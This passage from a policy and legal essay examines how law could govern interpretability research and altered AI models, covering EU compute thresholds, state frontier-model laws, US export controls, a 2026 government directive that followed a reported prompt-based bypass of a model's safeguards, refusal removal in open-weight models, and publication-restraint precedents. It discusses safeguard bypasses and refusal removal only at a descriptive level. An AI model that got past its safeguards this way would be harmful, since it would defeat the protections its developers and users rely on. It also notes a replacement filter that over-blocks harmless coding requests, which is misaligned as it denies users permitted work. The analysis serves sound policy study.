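and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Refusal removal involves no training run. Even if the Commission counted the work of running the model on 50,000 fragments to study its activations, that would be 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁴) = 7 × 10¹⁵, or 300 million times too little.

The threshold is a sensible way to spare small businesses from documenting a model they have only adjusted. But it is based on how much effort a modification takes, and removing a model's refusals is dangerous because it takes so little. A person who builds an altered model into a product may have other duties as the provider of an AI system. Under a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, a hosting company that learns of illegal content has to act on it or risk liability, but an altered language model is not usually illegal in itself.

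### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Neither law comes close to covering a university laboratory studying a downloaded model.

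The California law's list of incidents includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. This could cover an intruder who edited a closed model, but it fits open-weight models poorly because their licences generally allow modification. The law's whistleblower protections may matter more to interpretability researchers. A company may not retaliate against an employee whose job is to assess critical risks and who reports evidence of a catastrophic danger inside a model.

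Congress may replace these laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. After Democrats won both chambers in November, a House Democrat began reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than itself. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Of the federal proposals discussed here, this requirement would come closest to addressing the worry about models that improve themselves, but it would apply to developers and would not stop anyone from publishing a paper on how models interpret their own neurons.

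### What counts as an export?

US export controls can apply to individual researchers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The regulations apply to sending a controlled item abroad and also to releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, known as a deemed export. For example, if a professor in Ohio shows controlled technology to a Chinese doctoral student, the law treats that as an export to China.

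Two exclusions protect most academic work. According to BIS, the regulations do not apply to technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, or to the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The first exclusion also covers manuscripts on their way to publication, so authors can send drafts to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers. Under a question-and-answer supplement in the 2010 edition of the rules (GPO 2010), a scientist needs no licence to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal, because publication would make the results public.

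If a company gives a university controlled technology for fundamental research, the exclusions cover the results, but the technology remains controlled. An interpretability team could therefore be free to publish its findings about a closed model but still need a licence to let a foreign student work with the weights.

Researchers can also lose the protection by keeping their work secret. Florida International University's guidance, *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, warns that a project becomes subject to export controls if its leader accepts restrictions on publication or on foreign participants. This is a problem for some of the publication norms that safety researchers have proposed. A closed network whose members promise never to publish would lose both exclusions, and its American members might then need a licence to share a controlled result with a colleague in London.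 Differential publishing carries less risk if the team still intends to publish.

At present this is mostly a theoretical problem, because the control list has no separate category for interpretability methods. BIS even removed the category for advanced model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule containing it.

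But the exclusion for published work is only a regulation, and BIS has narrowed it before. Under the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, some published encryption software and certain files for making firearms remain controlled. BIS could try to add a similar exception for software that weakens a model's safeguards, but it would then have to defend the rule against a free-speech challenge.

### The June 2026 directive

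The US government has already used export controls to restrict access to a language model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, used either model. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

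Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and a report of this reached the government. Interpretability research played no part. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including a Chinese open-weight one, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

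The legal basis was weak. Commerce relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar point about chatbots, whose users send prompts and get answers without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code.

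The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone trains a new model on many of another model's answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to resemble a transfer of technology. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude the version of a program that computers run, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

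On 26 June, Commerce allowed selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick notice of serious weaknesses. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that an American company with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned. No court therefore decided whether using a model is an export.

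### What would such a rule mean for foreign researchers?

The argument that defeats the June order for ordinary customers helps interpretability researchers much less, because they want access to model internals that customers never see. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. If so, a foreign researcher would need a licence for white-box access to a controlled model, even in an American laboratory. Activations fall somewhere between text and weights, and nobody seems to have tested how the rules treat them. They reveal more about a model's workings than its answers do, so a cautious company would probably treat them like weights.

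This would complicate structured access. A service that let researchers read a closed model's activations would have to check nationality as well as competence, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advises AI companies and their customers to consider such checks. Embedded assessors would face the same restriction, and a company that could admit only Americans would lose many of the few people qualified to examine it. Foreign researchers could still study open-weight models, since weights that anyone can download and pass on would normally count as published. The rule would therefore push them away from the most capable models without covering the open ones, which are the easiest to alter.

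It could also discourage researchers from reporting weaknesses. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, and one report about one technique led to a worldwide shutdown within days. A researcher who expects that reaction might tell only the company and ask it to keep quiet, or might not look for weaknesses at all. *Redeploying Fable 5* proposes a shared scale for judging how serious a bypass is, based on how much capability it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it. These measures would also suit interpretability findings about safeguards. Refusal removal would rate as very broad, easy to use and easy to find, but the capability it adds would depend on the underlying model.

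BIS's November rule again concerns remote access, this time to chips. It applies when a data centre provides companies based in China or certain other countries with computing power above a set level, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. A typical interpretability experiment needs far less. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, then acted without it because the bill had not passed. The rule matters here mainly because it shows that the government still claims authority over services it once said were not exports.

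### Proposals about altered open-weight models

Members of Congress have taken an interest in altered models since NCITE demonstrated some to them in April 2026, but the bills that followed mostly address other issues. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July proposal that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. That power could not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

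A more direct rule would require developers to test, before release, how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards. California came close to this with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor lightly altered copies posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The original developer would therefore have been responsible for modifications that fall below the EU's one-third threshold, for which nobody is responsible under the EU's rules.

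It is hard to decide what a model should have to do to pass. If the law required safeguards to survive refusal removal, few if any open-weight models would pass, and the test would amount to a ban on releasing capable ones. A better test would measure how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, because developers could then release weak models freely and the law would not assume that refusals will last. This would also give interpretability researchers a reason to keep studying refusal openly, since someone has to find out whether safeguards can be made harder to remove.

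Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests that the leading laboratories release open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluation of the risks, in return for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. The proposal is partly a response to developers around the world now building on Chinese open-weight models by default. Their reliance on Chinese models limits the effect of any American test, because Washington can require Meta to test a model before release but cannot require the same of a laboratory in Hangzhou. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls on open-weight models can work only at particular chokepoints.

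One option is a law requiring hosting companies to check uploads, remove dangerous models after a warning or identify people who download them. Lawmakers would still have to define which altered models are dangerous. A narrow definition based on a model's purpose is easiest to defend. The British government took that approach in 2025 when it proposed making it a crime to possess, create or distribute a model designed to produce child sexual abuse images. A ban on every model with weakened refusals would also cover copies with legitimate users. Uploaders could respond to either rule by moving to a site in another country.

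Industry opposition to banning open weights is considerable. Nvidia organised the July letter against a ban after reports that the Trump administration was considering limits on Chinese models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic never signed. According to CBS News, the signatories' security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to simulate and respond to attacks. Hugging Face's experience during the July break-in supports this argument for open weights, but not for removing refusals.

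Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while closed developers lose customers to cheaper open models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he considers many of the laboratories' safety concerns genuine but also sees a commercial motive (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*).

### Could the US government stop a paper?

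The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects scientific papers. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which is an order or licensing rule that prevents publication rather than punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, although the government said publication would damage national security. To suppress an interpretability paper, officials would have to show a grave and immediate danger, and the documented harms of interpretability research fall far short of that.

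In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine called *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had gathered the material from public sources and interviews, but the judge thought the article might help more countries build such weapons. The government abandoned the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The case shows that a judge may accept a restraint if the possible harm is nuclear war and a specific statute, here the Atomic Energy Act, covers the information. No comparable statute exists for language models. The way the case ended is just as relevant, because if one writer can piece an idea together from public sources, others can too.

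The encryption disputes of the 1990s are a closer match, since they concerned mathematical methods and working code. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it.

- Phil Karn got permission to export a textbook on cryptography but not a disk with the same code printed in the book. A district court upheld the distinction in 1996.
- Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code is a form of expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court then withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before it could do so.
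- Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code for his students. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

These cases make it likely that a court would treat interpretability code as protected speech, but they don't rule out all government control of it. In 2001 a third appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A court could treat a ready-made tool for removing a model's refusals the same way. An article explaining how models represent refusal would have much stronger protection than the tool, and a file of altered weights would probably have weaker protection, because people don't read weights to learn an author's ideas.

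More recent challenges to export rules have left the constitutional question open. The State Department stopped regulating files for 3D-printed guns while a company was suing over them, and then argued that the claims were moot (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, Western District of Texas, 2023). In a case about arms-export licences, the Second Circuit (2020) found that the rules did not cover what the plaintiff planned to do, so it declined to rule on his constitutional challenge. The lawsuit over Fable 5 ended similarly. An agency can therefore delay a publication for months or years under a doubtful rule and withdraw the rule before a court strikes it down, and in a field that moves this fast, that delay may be all the agency wants.

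A government can also restrict publication by agreement. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, even though his book contained no classified information. Joining a government institute, or signing a confidentiality agreement to see a closed model, limits an interpretability researcher's freedom to publish far more than any current law could.

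### The bird-flu papers

The Netherlands has required a licence for a scientific paper on bird flu. The paper, by Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam, was one of two from which the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity wanted details removed in December 2011. The other was by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin. Each team had found changes that let H5N1, or a virus carrying one of its key genes, spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

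Redaction was hard to arrange. Health officials in other countries wanted the details to watch for dangerous strains, and nobody could find a workable way to send them only to approved people. Export law was part of the problem, because results withheld from the public would lose the exclusion for published research. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March 2012 the board examined revised manuscripts and changed its advice to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

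The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*, an American journal. EU rules on dual-use goods covered technology connected with the virus. The rules exempted basic scientific research, but the government did not accept that his work qualified. Fouchier threatened to publish anyway, then applied under protest and received the licence in April. *Science* published the paper in June 2012. His employer challenged the licence requirement, and a Dutch court sided with the government in September 2013. An appeals court later set that judgment aside without deciding whether a licence had been required, because the researchers had already received one and had nothing left to contest.

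The advisory board's part in the dispute shows that non-binding advice can delay a paper for months, and that experts may reverse their advice once they see more evidence. Both papers were published in full, so the dispute is not evidence that redaction protects the public. The Dutch case shows that a democratic government can require a licence before publication, but no court ruled on whether the government could have refused one. The American exclusion for work on its way to publication would have covered the same manuscript if it had been sent from Wisconsin.

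To treat an interpretability paper this way, a European government would need a legal category that covers it. The EU control list names dangerous viruses but has no comparable entry for methods of examining language models. If it did, researchers could make a good case that a study of how networks store concepts is basic research, but a weaker case for a tested method of defeating a monitor. The government could also have little time to act, because an interpretability team can post a preprint on the day it finishes writing, whereas Fouchier's paper spent months with a journal and an advisory board before publication.
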